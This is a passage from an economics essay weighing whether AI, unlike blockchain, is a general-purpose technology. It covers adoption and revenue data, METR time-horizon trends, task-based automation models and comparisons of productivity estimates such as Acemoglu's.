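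The 2010 column shows a bigger problem, which is that the method would have missed machine learning that year, when employers wanted it in only a few industries. Two years later, an image-recognition contest made clear the commercial promise of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Blockchain in 2019 was almost exactly as broad as machine learning in 2010 and had over twice as many job postings, so its poor ranks might just mean that it was early.

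The research figures give some reason to doubt this. In 2010 machine learning already had nearly twice as many research postings as blockchain had in 2019, despite having fewer than half as many postings overall, which suggests that more people were trying to develop it further. Events since 2019 have also supported the ranking, since machine learning led to today's AI models while blockchain's main new success was the stablecoin. However, this is only one correct prediction, and cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications also had strong results.

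### Generative AI and the three criteria

The job data end three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they provide little direct evidence about generative AI, which produces text, images and code. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, Bresnahan (2024) described the early commercial uses of AI as "narrow but extremely profitable" and thought that AI would need some new innovations to become general-purpose across many commercial sectors.

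Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, argued against calling large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, a general-purpose technology. They used a different definition, by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, which requires a single recognisable technology with wide use, many different uses and many spillovers. They argued that language models were not one technology, that most of the economy hardly used them, and that it was too early to judge the spillovers. They attributed ChatGPT's sudden popularity mainly to its simple interface, since other programs could already use the underlying models.

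Two years later, the argument about use has lost most of its force, as the figures below show. The argument about a single technology matters less under Bresnahan's definition, which allows close complements to count together. Economists who favour the label also use the point about ChatGPT. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, count ChatGPT's interface as an example of the third criterion, an invention that builds on the core technology and brings it to more people. A refrigerator is similarly a way of using electricity. Their other examples include programs that help software developers inside their usual tools, and AI agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims.

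For the second criterion, continuing improvement, Baily and colleagues cite falling costs as well as better test scores. Through 2024, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. A $349 graphics chip in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations per second, and a $299 one in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion, nearly 60 times as many per dollar. Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is general-purpose. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* reaches a similar view from early evidence and warns that productivity gains may not come at once.

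### Is AI the new blockchain?

Many people who remember the 2010s are unconvinced by all this. They were told then that blockchain would transform banking, shipping, medicine and government, and now they hear the same about AI, sometimes from the same investors and consultants. Companies that once put "blockchain" in their marketing now put "AI" there. The labels also keep getting grander. Willison (2026) mentions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that a US executive order on "Super Intelligence" now affects the agency that surveys firms about AI.

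This objection is right that anyone who believes AI will be important only because confident people in the technology industry predict it should be less convinced after blockchain. But successful technologies were hyped too. Bresnahan notes that when scientists were building the first computers, many people forecast that computers would be useful for everything. Those forecasts gave firms no idea what to build, but they turned out to be more or less right.

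Suppose that twenty technologies attract equal hype and two of them turn out to be general-purpose. A technology picked at random from the twenty has a 10% chance of being general-purpose. Learning that one of the others failed barely changes that estimate, since most of them were going to fail anyway. Suppose also that both successes, but only two of the eighteen failures, find paying users in many sectors within a few years. A technology with such users then has a 50% chance of being general-purpose. The sensible response to the objection is therefore to look for early signs that are common among successes and rare among failures.

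One such sign is voluntary use. Brokers had to prepare for ASX's new ledger. Blockchain also had many voluntary users, but most were buying, selling and holding cryptocurrency. AI has spread quickly among people who use it to help with other tasks. According to surveys that Baily and colleagues cite, 64% of American teenagers have used an AI chatbot, and more than half of those have used one to look for information and to help with schoolwork.

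Gallup reported in November 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, up from 50% and 13% in the last quarter of 2025. Some employers now tell their staff to use AI, so these figures partly reflect managers' enthusiasm. The much smaller daily figure is better evidence, because using AI a few times a year is a low bar.

The Census Bureau asks American businesses about AI every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which raised the share to about 18%. The share then rose to about a quarter by December 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), and the new question does not explain that later rise. Willison's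 chart of the October data shows 40.7% among firms with at least 250 staff and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49.

Other surveys give much higher figures. In November 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 88% of companies used AI, when the Census Bureau's figure was below 20%. Baily and colleagues think the main reason is that the Census sample represents all American firms, few of which are large, while McKinsey's is a convenience sample with many big corporations. The Census figure is a safer guide to how far AI has spread through the economy.

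There seems to be no comparable survey of business use of blockchain, so this comparison again relies on job postings. Burning Glass collected about 20 million postings in an average year, so the 15,829 that mentioned blockchain in 2019, when Bitcoin was ten years old, were fewer than one in a thousand. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 7% of American postings mentioned AI or related skills, according to figures that Baily and colleagues take from Lightcast, the successor to Burning Glass. The comparison is inexact because the AI category is broader and machine learning is much older than ChatGPT, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

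AI's spread across sectors is still uneven. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 31% of job postings mentioned AI in May 2026, over four times the average. In case studies of healthcare, finance and electricity supply, companies were experimenting with generative AI but often ran into regulation, high costs or a shortage of skilled people, and some of their projects had disappointed so far. A sceptic could fairly say that AI is well established in programming but still experimental elsewhere.

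Revenue is a second sign. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Blockchain's headline figure at a similar age was the total value of all bitcoins, which was $180 billion after eight years. People may buy a bitcoin because they expect to sell it for more later, but nobody buys access to Claude for that reason. Revenue can mislead too, since some customers are experimenting and some are start-ups spending their investors' money, though a customer who gets nothing from a subscription can cancel it.

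The evidence on profits is much less favourable. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

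So far, growing use and growing revenue favour AI over blockchain, but higher profits among the firms that use AI are not yet evident. A general-purpose technology would look like this before its users had done much co-invention, but so would a fad. The two should become easier to tell apart with time. The executives in the survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, so by 2029 it should be possible to see whether they were right.

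These signs also do not show that investors have priced AI correctly. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If its revenue grows more slowly than it expects, it and its investors could lose a great deal of money. Economists generally count the internet as a general-purpose technology, yet shares in internet companies collapsed between 2000 and 2002 and many of the companies went bankrupt, while the number of people online kept rising. A crash in AI shares might make AI more expensive or delay the next models, but firms that had found a good use for it would still have a reason to pay for it.

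## Uses that depend on capabilities not yet known

Many firms have found uses for AI, but premise 2, that AI is open-ended, is about uses that nobody has found yet. People might not know three things here, and the evidence on each is different.

Current models may have abilities that nobody has tested. For example, one might be good at spotting mistakes in hospital discharge letters, but nobody will know until someone gives it a few hundred letters and checks the results. Later models will probably have abilities that today's models lack, and testing today's models cannot reveal those. Nobody knows which abilities will make money, either. A model could be excellent at something nobody wants to buy, or at something so many rival models do equally well that nobody makes much money from it.

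### Why nobody can list a model's abilities in advance

Ledger designers start with a written list of what the finished system should do, which is why Accenture could say what percentage of ASX's planned software was ready for testing. Nobody could give a comparable figure for an AI model.

A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous range of text, most of which developers did not choose to teach a particular skill. It therefore gets practice at whatever the text contains, including contracts, recipes, computer programs and letters in old French. If a hospital wants its database to do something new, it has to pay a programmer, so someone decides beforehand whether the idea is worth the money. Users can try an idea on a language model by writing a sentence or two in ordinary language, so people who can't program can try things that no developer considered.

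Developers can predict fairly well that a larger model with more data will make fewer errors on average, but they find it much harder to predict which new tasks it will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pre-training. One of these, inference-time scaling, lets a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The model can then solve problems that it would get wrong if it had to answer at once, so a finished model's abilities depend partly on how much computing power its user will pay for.

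Blockchain leaves some room for new uses. Anyone can write a smart contract, and Bitcoin's inventor did not plan for stablecoins. Ordinary computers are open-ended in the same way, since the people who built the first ones did not have spreadsheets in mind. But someone has to think of each new use for a computer or smart contract and write a program for it, whereas an AI model can already have the ability before anyone thinks of the use.

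### An unplanned use: old ciphers

In 1809 someone on Napoleon's side wrote to one of his generals in two dozen lines of cipher, giving the positions of French and allied troops. The letter was still unsolved when Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which broke the cipher in six hours. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. He checked the result with Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo said in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of his list since mid-September.

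Researchers had already been developing AI models specially for ciphers, but the rush of solutions came when OpenAI and Anthropic released better general-purpose models. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, the security writer Schneier (2026) compared this to AI's success in mathematics, which also involves a lot of searching and testing. His example was a 370-year-old cipher that a Claude model had solved in 44 minutes, although a reader replied with a link to a purported refutation.

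The ciphers are good evidence that general training can produce an ability people discover only later, but not that such abilities are economically valuable. Church said that historians "have more important problems to solve", which is why so many ciphers sat unattended, and most of the people solving them are hobbyists. Tomokiyo also expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years, because there is too little relevant data to help an AI solve them.

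### Have capabilities outrun expectations?

A single surprising use could be a fluke, so METR's measure, which covers many models, is helpful. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

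According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid the human testers extra for speed or success and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, doubling about every seven months.

If that rate had continued from one hour in March 2025, the best models would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the best public models reach up to 27 hours and that the current doubling time is about 3.6 months.

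METR measured the two figures in this comparison on different sets of tasks, and the later set was harder. When it changed its task set in January 2026, METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

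The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth since early 2025 in the length of tasks AI can complete more impressive than the growth just before it, because all of the later growth was beyond 30 minutes.

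These numbers have been hard to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks a new Claude model scored about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours suggests that the original forecast was about right, at least for public models and allowing for the change of tasks.

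In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but AI scored 94% by September. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

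Other reviews are less one-sided. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that events had moved at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of very rapid progress, a figure they later raised to 75%. Some people in the industry predicted that AI agents would start doing ordinary jobs in 2025, but this did not happen, as the computer scientist Newport points out in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*

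Premise 2 is that capabilities are hard to foresee, so forecasts that are too high fit it as well as forecasts that are too low. Most recent errors in forecasting capability test results have been underestimates, some of them enormous. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now.

### Strong on one task, weak on the next

A model that is good at one task may be bad at a similar one. Bengio and colleagues call this "jagged" performance. In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

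OpenAI found the same thing among its own researchers' AI agents (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching for problems while a new model trains. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, the programs that run a trained model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). An outsider would have had no particular reason to expect such a gap between two jobs in the same company and field.

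The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. That implies a 50% time horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this kind of work, about a tenth of what METR found on its tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds far larger gaps. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google, and the gap was widening. Naam estimated the benchmark figures from other tests instead of using METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. But real work does seem considerably harder for AI than test tasks of the same length.

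One reason is that training favours work a computer can check. Rewarding a model for correct answers works well in mathematics and programming, but much less well for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

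METR's graph is about software, which limits how far anyone can generalise from its results. A bank that wants to know whether a model can handle complaints, for example, has to test it on complaints. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who post the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

### A plan or a blank cheque?

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine takes this open-endedness to an extreme in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (2025), where he describes the generic AI business model as building an artificial superintelligence, asking it how to make money, and doing what it says. The answers he jokingly suggests include internet advertising, buying and merging pest-control firms, and stealing everyone's cryptocurrency.

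This isn't much of a plan. Investors normally hear what a company will sell and to whom, so they can point out flaws in the idea, but Levine's company cannot tell them. It resembles a special purpose acquisition company (or blank-cheque company), which raises money to buy a business it has not yet chosen. Shareholders in those companies, however, can usually ask for their money back when they learn which business it is. Investors in Levine's company could not, because their money would have been spent on chips and electricity by the time a superintelligence had identified a business.

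A good answer would not guarantee a profit either. If two companies had equally capable AIs, both might get the same answer and compete until neither earned much from it. Acting on some answers would require a licence, a factory or customers who trust the seller, and acting on others, such as stealing cryptocurrency, would be a crime. So even someone who knew exactly what future models could do would have to work out which abilities would be profitable and for whom.

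Still, it can be reasonable to pay for something without knowing its uses. A firm that hires a bright graduate doesn't know what she will be doing in ten years, but it has a fair idea of what graduates are worth because it has employed them before. Nobody has that experience with a superintelligence.

The automation argument is more specific than Levine's sketch because it suggests a way to make money, which is to do work that employers already pay people for. That market exists, and its prices are known. Today's AI companies are somewhere between the two. Anthropic's customers pay for things that Claude can already do, but the company's spending commitments make sense only if its models become useful for much more.

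### How much depends on the least certain case

A calculation with invented figures shows what makes the argument strong. Suppose that in ten years AI could add 1% to a country's annual output as an office tool, 5% as a major technology, or 30% as a replacement for much paid work. An optimist and a sceptic agree on these effects and on the probability of the 5% case. They disagree only about how to divide the remaining probability between the other two.

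| Effect on output | Optimist's probability | Adds to average | Sceptic's probability | Adds to average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 0.50 | 62% | 0.62 |
| 5% | 35% | 1.75 | 35% | 1.75 |
| 30% | 15% | 4.50 | 3% | 0.90 |
| **Average** | | **6.75%** | | **3.27%** |

Two thirds of the optimist's average comes from the 30% case, which the optimist considers unlikely. Cutting its probability from 15% to 3% more than halves the average. Each percentage point of probability moved from the 1% case to the 30% case adds 0.29 to the average, while a point moved to the 5% case adds only 0.04. Evidence about how well AI works as an office tool is fairly plentiful, but it mostly helps to distinguish the 1% case from the 5% case, which hardly affects the average. The argument therefore depends mainly on the probability of the 30% case, which is its least certain part.

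That alone is no reason to reject it. People sensibly insure their houses against fire although few houses burn down. But insurers have records of many fires, and there are no records of economies in which machines could do most paid work, so both 15% and 3% seem defensible guesses. Todd's review is a modest reason to prefer 15%, because people who gave low odds to big advances in AI have recently forecast badly. The reason is only modest because the 30% case needs the economy to change as well as the models, and people who expected little economic change have so far forecast well.

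Both the optimist and the sceptic think that a 1% rise in output is the most likely result, so the optimist's average of 6.75% is not a prediction.

### What would count against the premise

A sceptic might object that no evidence could count against premise 2. Its supporters count a model's impressive results as evidence for it, and when a model fails, they can reply that the capability has not arrived yet.

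This is a good objection to anyone who says only that AI could do anything. Vague dates make the problem worse. Newport quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the industry had overpredicted and that the "Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate description of what was happening. Karpathy may well be right, but nobody can mark that prediction wrong until the mid-2030s. A defender of premise 2 should say now what would change their mind, and there are several candidates:

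- **Time horizons stop growing.** If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours will become about 270 by November 2027. At the older rate of seven months, it will become about 90. A figure still close to 30, after another year of heavy spending on computing power, would suggest that later models will bring fewer new abilities than supporters expect.
- **Models gain skills only where developers have trained them for those skills.** AI would then be more like ordinary software, with someone designing each use in advance. The ciphers are evidence against this, but several years without similar surprises would be evidence for it.
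- **The weakness in judgment persists.** If METR's staff still found every AI-designed test useless in 2029, it would be fair to conclude that AI's abilities were open-ended only within work that a computer can check.
- **Performance on real work stays flat while test scores rise.** OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in its 2026 report. If that share hardly moved over the next two years, the longer horizons on METR's tasks would be a poor guide to what employers can use.

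None of these would refute the premise, but each should lower the probability a reasonable person gives to the 30% case. If a defender saw all four and did not lower it, the sceptic's complaint would be justified. A fall in AI companies' share prices would be much weaker evidence, because prices also depend on competition and interest rates.

Some predictions about unknown capabilities can be checked. The State of AI Report publishes forecasts each year and grades them the next. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without any upgrade to the underlying model. Employers expect roughly that much improvement from a new employee, and it should be clear by the end of 2027 whether any AI agent has achieved it.

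## How AI replaces paid work, and why that reaches every sector

Premise 3 is that AI may become able to do most paid work, and premise 4 is that every sector pays for labour. Economists usually study both claims with models that divide work into tasks.

### Production as a set of tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out a well-known version of the task-based model of automation in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). To produce anything, a firm has to complete a list of tasks, and it gives each one to a person or a machine. New technology can move tasks from people to machines, but it can also add tasks to the list, including some that people do better than machines.

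A hypothetical firm inspects houses and advises the owners on cutting their heating bills. Each survey takes ten hours of work at $40 an hour, and the firm sells 1,000 a year at cost, $400 each. It then switches the writing-up, which took three of the ten hours, to an AI that does the same work for $30 a survey.

This displaces some labour. A survey now needs seven hours of paid work, so 1,000 surveys need 7,000 hours instead of 10,000. But a survey also costs only $310, and if the firm cuts its price to match, more people will want one. If it sells 1,200, it needs 8,400 hours. Economists call this the productivity effect. It extends beyond the firm, because customers who would have bought a survey anyway have $90 left to spend on things that other people make. New tasks can also add work, which economists call reinstatement. The firm might start selling a two-hour follow-up visit to check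 the builders' work, which few owners could afford before. If 800 customers buy one, that adds 1,600 hours and brings the total back to 10,000.

The hours in this model need not balance like this. If sales had risen only to 1,050 and nobody had wanted a follow-up visit, the firm would have needed 7,350 hours. The firm also saves the three hours as soon as the AI works, whereas the extra sales have to wait until customers hear about the lower price, and the visits until someone thinks of them. And someone who writes good reports may not be the person the firm wants to send on visits.

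### When a firm switches

A firm does not hand over a task just because an AI can do it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give a simple rule for the decision. Let w be the wage for the hour a person would need, c the cost of the computing power (including failed attempts), and v the fraction of an hour that someone spends checking and correcting the AI's work. The firm uses AI when

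c + v × w ≤ w

An hour-long task costs $40 when done by a worker paid $40 an hour. If AI can do it with $6 of compute and 15 minutes of review at the same wage, it costs $6 + $10 = $16, and the firm switches. If the review takes a full hour, the AI costs $46, and the firm never switches, however cheap computing becomes, because the review alone costs as much as doing the task. The table adds two more cases.

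| Hourly wage | Compute | Review | Cost with AI | Firm chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | $6 | 15 minutes | $16 | AI |
| $40 | $6 | 60 minutes | $46 | Person |
| $5 | $6 | 15 minutes | $7.25 | Person |
| $40 | $38 | None | $38 | AI |

Review time matters at least as much as the price of computing. In the first row, free computing would save the firm another $6 per task, but cutting review from 15 minutes to five would save $6.67.

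The third row has the same AI as the first, but workers earn $5 an hour, so the firm keeps its staff. The same capability can therefore transform an industry in one country but not in another.

The last row illustrates a point Acemoglu often makes. A worker loses an hour of paid work and the firm saves only $2, so there is almost no productivity effect to create work elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports Acemoglu's view that automation brings large productivity gains only where machines are significantly cheaper or better than people. Firms will automate for much smaller savings.

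The rule leaves out the cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems. If that costs $120,000 and the firm saves $24 per task, it needs 5,000 tasks to recover the cost. A large insurer might do that many in a week, while a small one with 500 a year would need ten years. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge this and assume, for established kinds of work, that the infrastructure already exists.

Even a firm that adopts AI may not cut jobs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates four stages: exposure (AI could affect a task), adoption, the reassignment of tasks, and the change in employment. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, similarly distinguishes the share of tasks that AI could replace from the share that firms do replace, which moves gradually towards the first. Premise 3 is about what AI could replace. An exposure figure is not a forecast of unemployment, because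 it doesn't account for the three later stages.

### Why the rule applies in every sector

The rule does not depend on what the firm sells. An airline, a hospital and a brewery all employ someone to match invoices to orders, and if AI makes financial sense for that task in one of them, it probably does in the others. This is what premise 4 means in economic terms.

Esposito and Zhang cite a 2024 estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. The estimate includes tasks that a person could do faster with a model's help, so it does not measure how many jobs AI could do.

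AI could reach every sector but affect some more than others. *Anthropic又发文* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese press report on an economic model from Anthropic, describes how AI might change a nurse's day. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions and plan shifts, and it can take over recording vital signs and ordering supplies. It may also give the nurse the new task of checking its decisions about which patients are most urgent. A hospital would still need nurses, but it would pay for fewer hours of nursing paperwork. A software company might hand over far more of its work to AI.

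### Comparing the ceilings

To compare how much the two technologies could add to the economy, economists often start with a version of a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. To a first approximation, the gain is the affected share of total costs multiplied by the proportional saving. If an economy spends 1% of its resources on something that becomes 10% cheaper, it frees 0.1% of its resources for other uses.

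Suppose record-keeping makes up 10% of costs in a sector worth 8% of the economy, and a blockchain halves that cost. The saving is 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.5, or 0.4% of the economy's costs. Now suppose labour makes up 55% of the economy's costs, and AI does 20% of labour's tasks 30% more cheaply. The saving is 0.55 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3.3%. If AI does 60% of the tasks, the saving is 9.9%.

This slightly understates how much of the economy blockchain could affect, since every sector keeps records. The second row of the table accounts for that by assuming that the other 92% of the economy spends 2% of its costs on record-keeping.

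| What becomes cheaper | Share of all costs | Saving | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record-keeping in one sector | 0.8% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Record-keeping in every sector | 2.6% | 50% | 1.3% |
| 20% of labour's tasks | 11% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 60% of labour's tasks | 33% | 30% | 9.9% |

Halving what firms spend on records would take automation as well as a ledger, because much of that spending is wages for people who type in figures, chase missing forms and query mistakes. A ledger does not do these tasks. So even if every sector spent 10% of its costs on records, blockchain alone would not halve that spending and save 5% of total costs, which would be more than the saving in the third row.

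All of these figures are invented, and different ones would change the gains. But only very odd figures would make the ceiling on blockchain's gains higher than the ceiling on AI's. Economists estimate that labour's share of the economy is between 50% and 60%, while record-keeping can only be a part of what firms spend.

### Why the rule fails for large changes

The rule holds each activity's share of costs fixed, so it works for small changes but not for large ones, which alter the shares. Suppose a software product costs $50 in programming and $50 in finding out what customers want. If programming becomes 10% cheaper, the product costs $95, and the rule correctly gives a saving of 5%. If programming becomes ten times cheaper, the product costs $55. If it becomes ten times cheaper again, the original 50% share would imply another saving of 45%, but the cost only falls to $50.50, a saving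 of about 8%. Finding out what customers want has become a bottleneck task, which *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls a weak link.

The rule can also underestimate gains. When computing became cheaper, people bought so much more of it that its share of spending grew, and each later improvement was worth more than the old share implied. Something that does not exist yet has no share of costs, so the rule gives a value of zero for a drug that AI might discover, as it would have for stablecoins before they existed.

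The rule also assumes that the economy finds a use for whatever it saves. If AI frees a million people from their jobs, the economy gets the full gain if they find equally productive work, but less if half of them stay unemployed. This assumption matters little when AI does 2% of tasks but a great deal when it does 60%, so the 9.9% in the table is much less reliable than the 0.4%.

### A free ledger and a free worker

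Another test avoids the formula. Imagine that each technology worked perfectly and cost nothing, and ask what people would still have to do.

If a ledger were free and flawless, every payment would settle at once and nobody could lose, alter or forge an entry. Banks could close their reconciliation departments, and buying a house would involve less paperwork. But the lender would still have to judge whether the buyer will repay, and someone would still have to build the house. A hospital would have a perfect record of each patient's blood pressure, but a nurse would still have to measure it.

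A free, flawless worker with a capable body could do any task that a person can. If it worked only through a computer, it could assess loans, draw house plans and handle hospital paperwork, but it could not lay bricks or bathe patients. With either kind of worker, land, materials and energy would still be scarce. People would still want some things specifically from a person, such as a friend's company, and someone would still have to decide what the work was for.

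The free worker could keep the ledger as well as do work that the free ledger could not. If everyone trusted the worker, there would be little need for many computers to check one another's records, although people who distrusted whoever controlled the worker might still want those checks.

The test has a weakness, because it measures how much a technology would change if perfected but doesn't measure how likely it is to get close to that. A free, flawless teleporter would also change every sector, yet no sensible firm is planning for one. The ledger is more likely than AI to get close to its ideal, because ordinary databases already do most of what a perfect ledger would.

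### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the same kind of rule to real estimates and got a small number. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs:

- Tasks exposed to AI account for 20% of GDP.
- Firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years.
- AI lowers the cost of such a task by 27% on average.
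- Labour's share of the value of what the economy produces, adjusted for exposure to AI, is 53.5%.

Multiplying the first two gives 4.6% of tasks. Multiplying all four gives a gain of 0.66% in total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. That is 0.07 percentage points a year, too little for most people to notice. Lichtenberg reported in June 2026 that Acemoglu still expected AI to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term and to raise productivity by roughly 0.55% in a decade.

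If Acemoglu is right, the contrast between AI and blockchain nearly disappears for now. His 0.66% gain is half of what the table above shows for halving the cost of record-keeping in every sector, though no blockchain has come close to doing that. With his other inputs unchanged, AI would exceed the record-keeping gain only after taking over about 9% of tasks.

Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on the share of tasks that AI takes on, with each extra percentage point adding about 0.14 percentage points to the gain. If AI took on all of the exposed tasks, the share would rise from 4.6% to 20% and the gain would be 2.9%. At a 60% share, the gain would be 8.7%. In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%. That is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, mostly because their share of tasks is 6.5 times as large.

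*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for three scenarios that run to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, published the paper, but the scenarios cover nearly the whole range of opinion.

| Estimate | Tasks AI takes on | Saving per task | Productivity gain | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% | 10 years |
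| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 26% | 0.7% | 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 36% | 3.1% | 6 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 55% | 13.4% | 6 years |

In the extreme scenario, the simple rule of multiplying the inputs together gives 14.4%, a percentage point more than the full simulation.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives an even higher estimate, based on experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Each year of progress in the best models cut the time people needed by 8%. Extrapolating this gave an average productivity boost of 175% per task over the decade and a gain of about 20% for the whole economy. The 20% figure is probably too high. With a boost of 175%, a person does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so each task takes 36% of the time it used to,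 a saving of 64%. The calculation appears to multiply by 175% instead of the 64% the rule calls for, and correcting this lowers the 20% to about 7%. It also seems to assume that firms use AI for every exposed task, an assumption Acemoglu rejects.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* argues more convincingly that Acemoglu's saving of 27% is out of date, because it comes from experiments with older models. But doubling the saving to 54% only doubles the result, to 1.3%. A large result would require AI to take on many more tasks, so the disagreement is again about premise 3.

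Another criticism is that the rule misses the most important effects, such as faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI made science and engineering even modestly more productive, the rate of productivity growth could double. This is a fair objection to any claim that 0.66% covers everything AI might do. But it does not show that the omitted effects will be large, and they are harder to estimate than the ones Acemoglu included.

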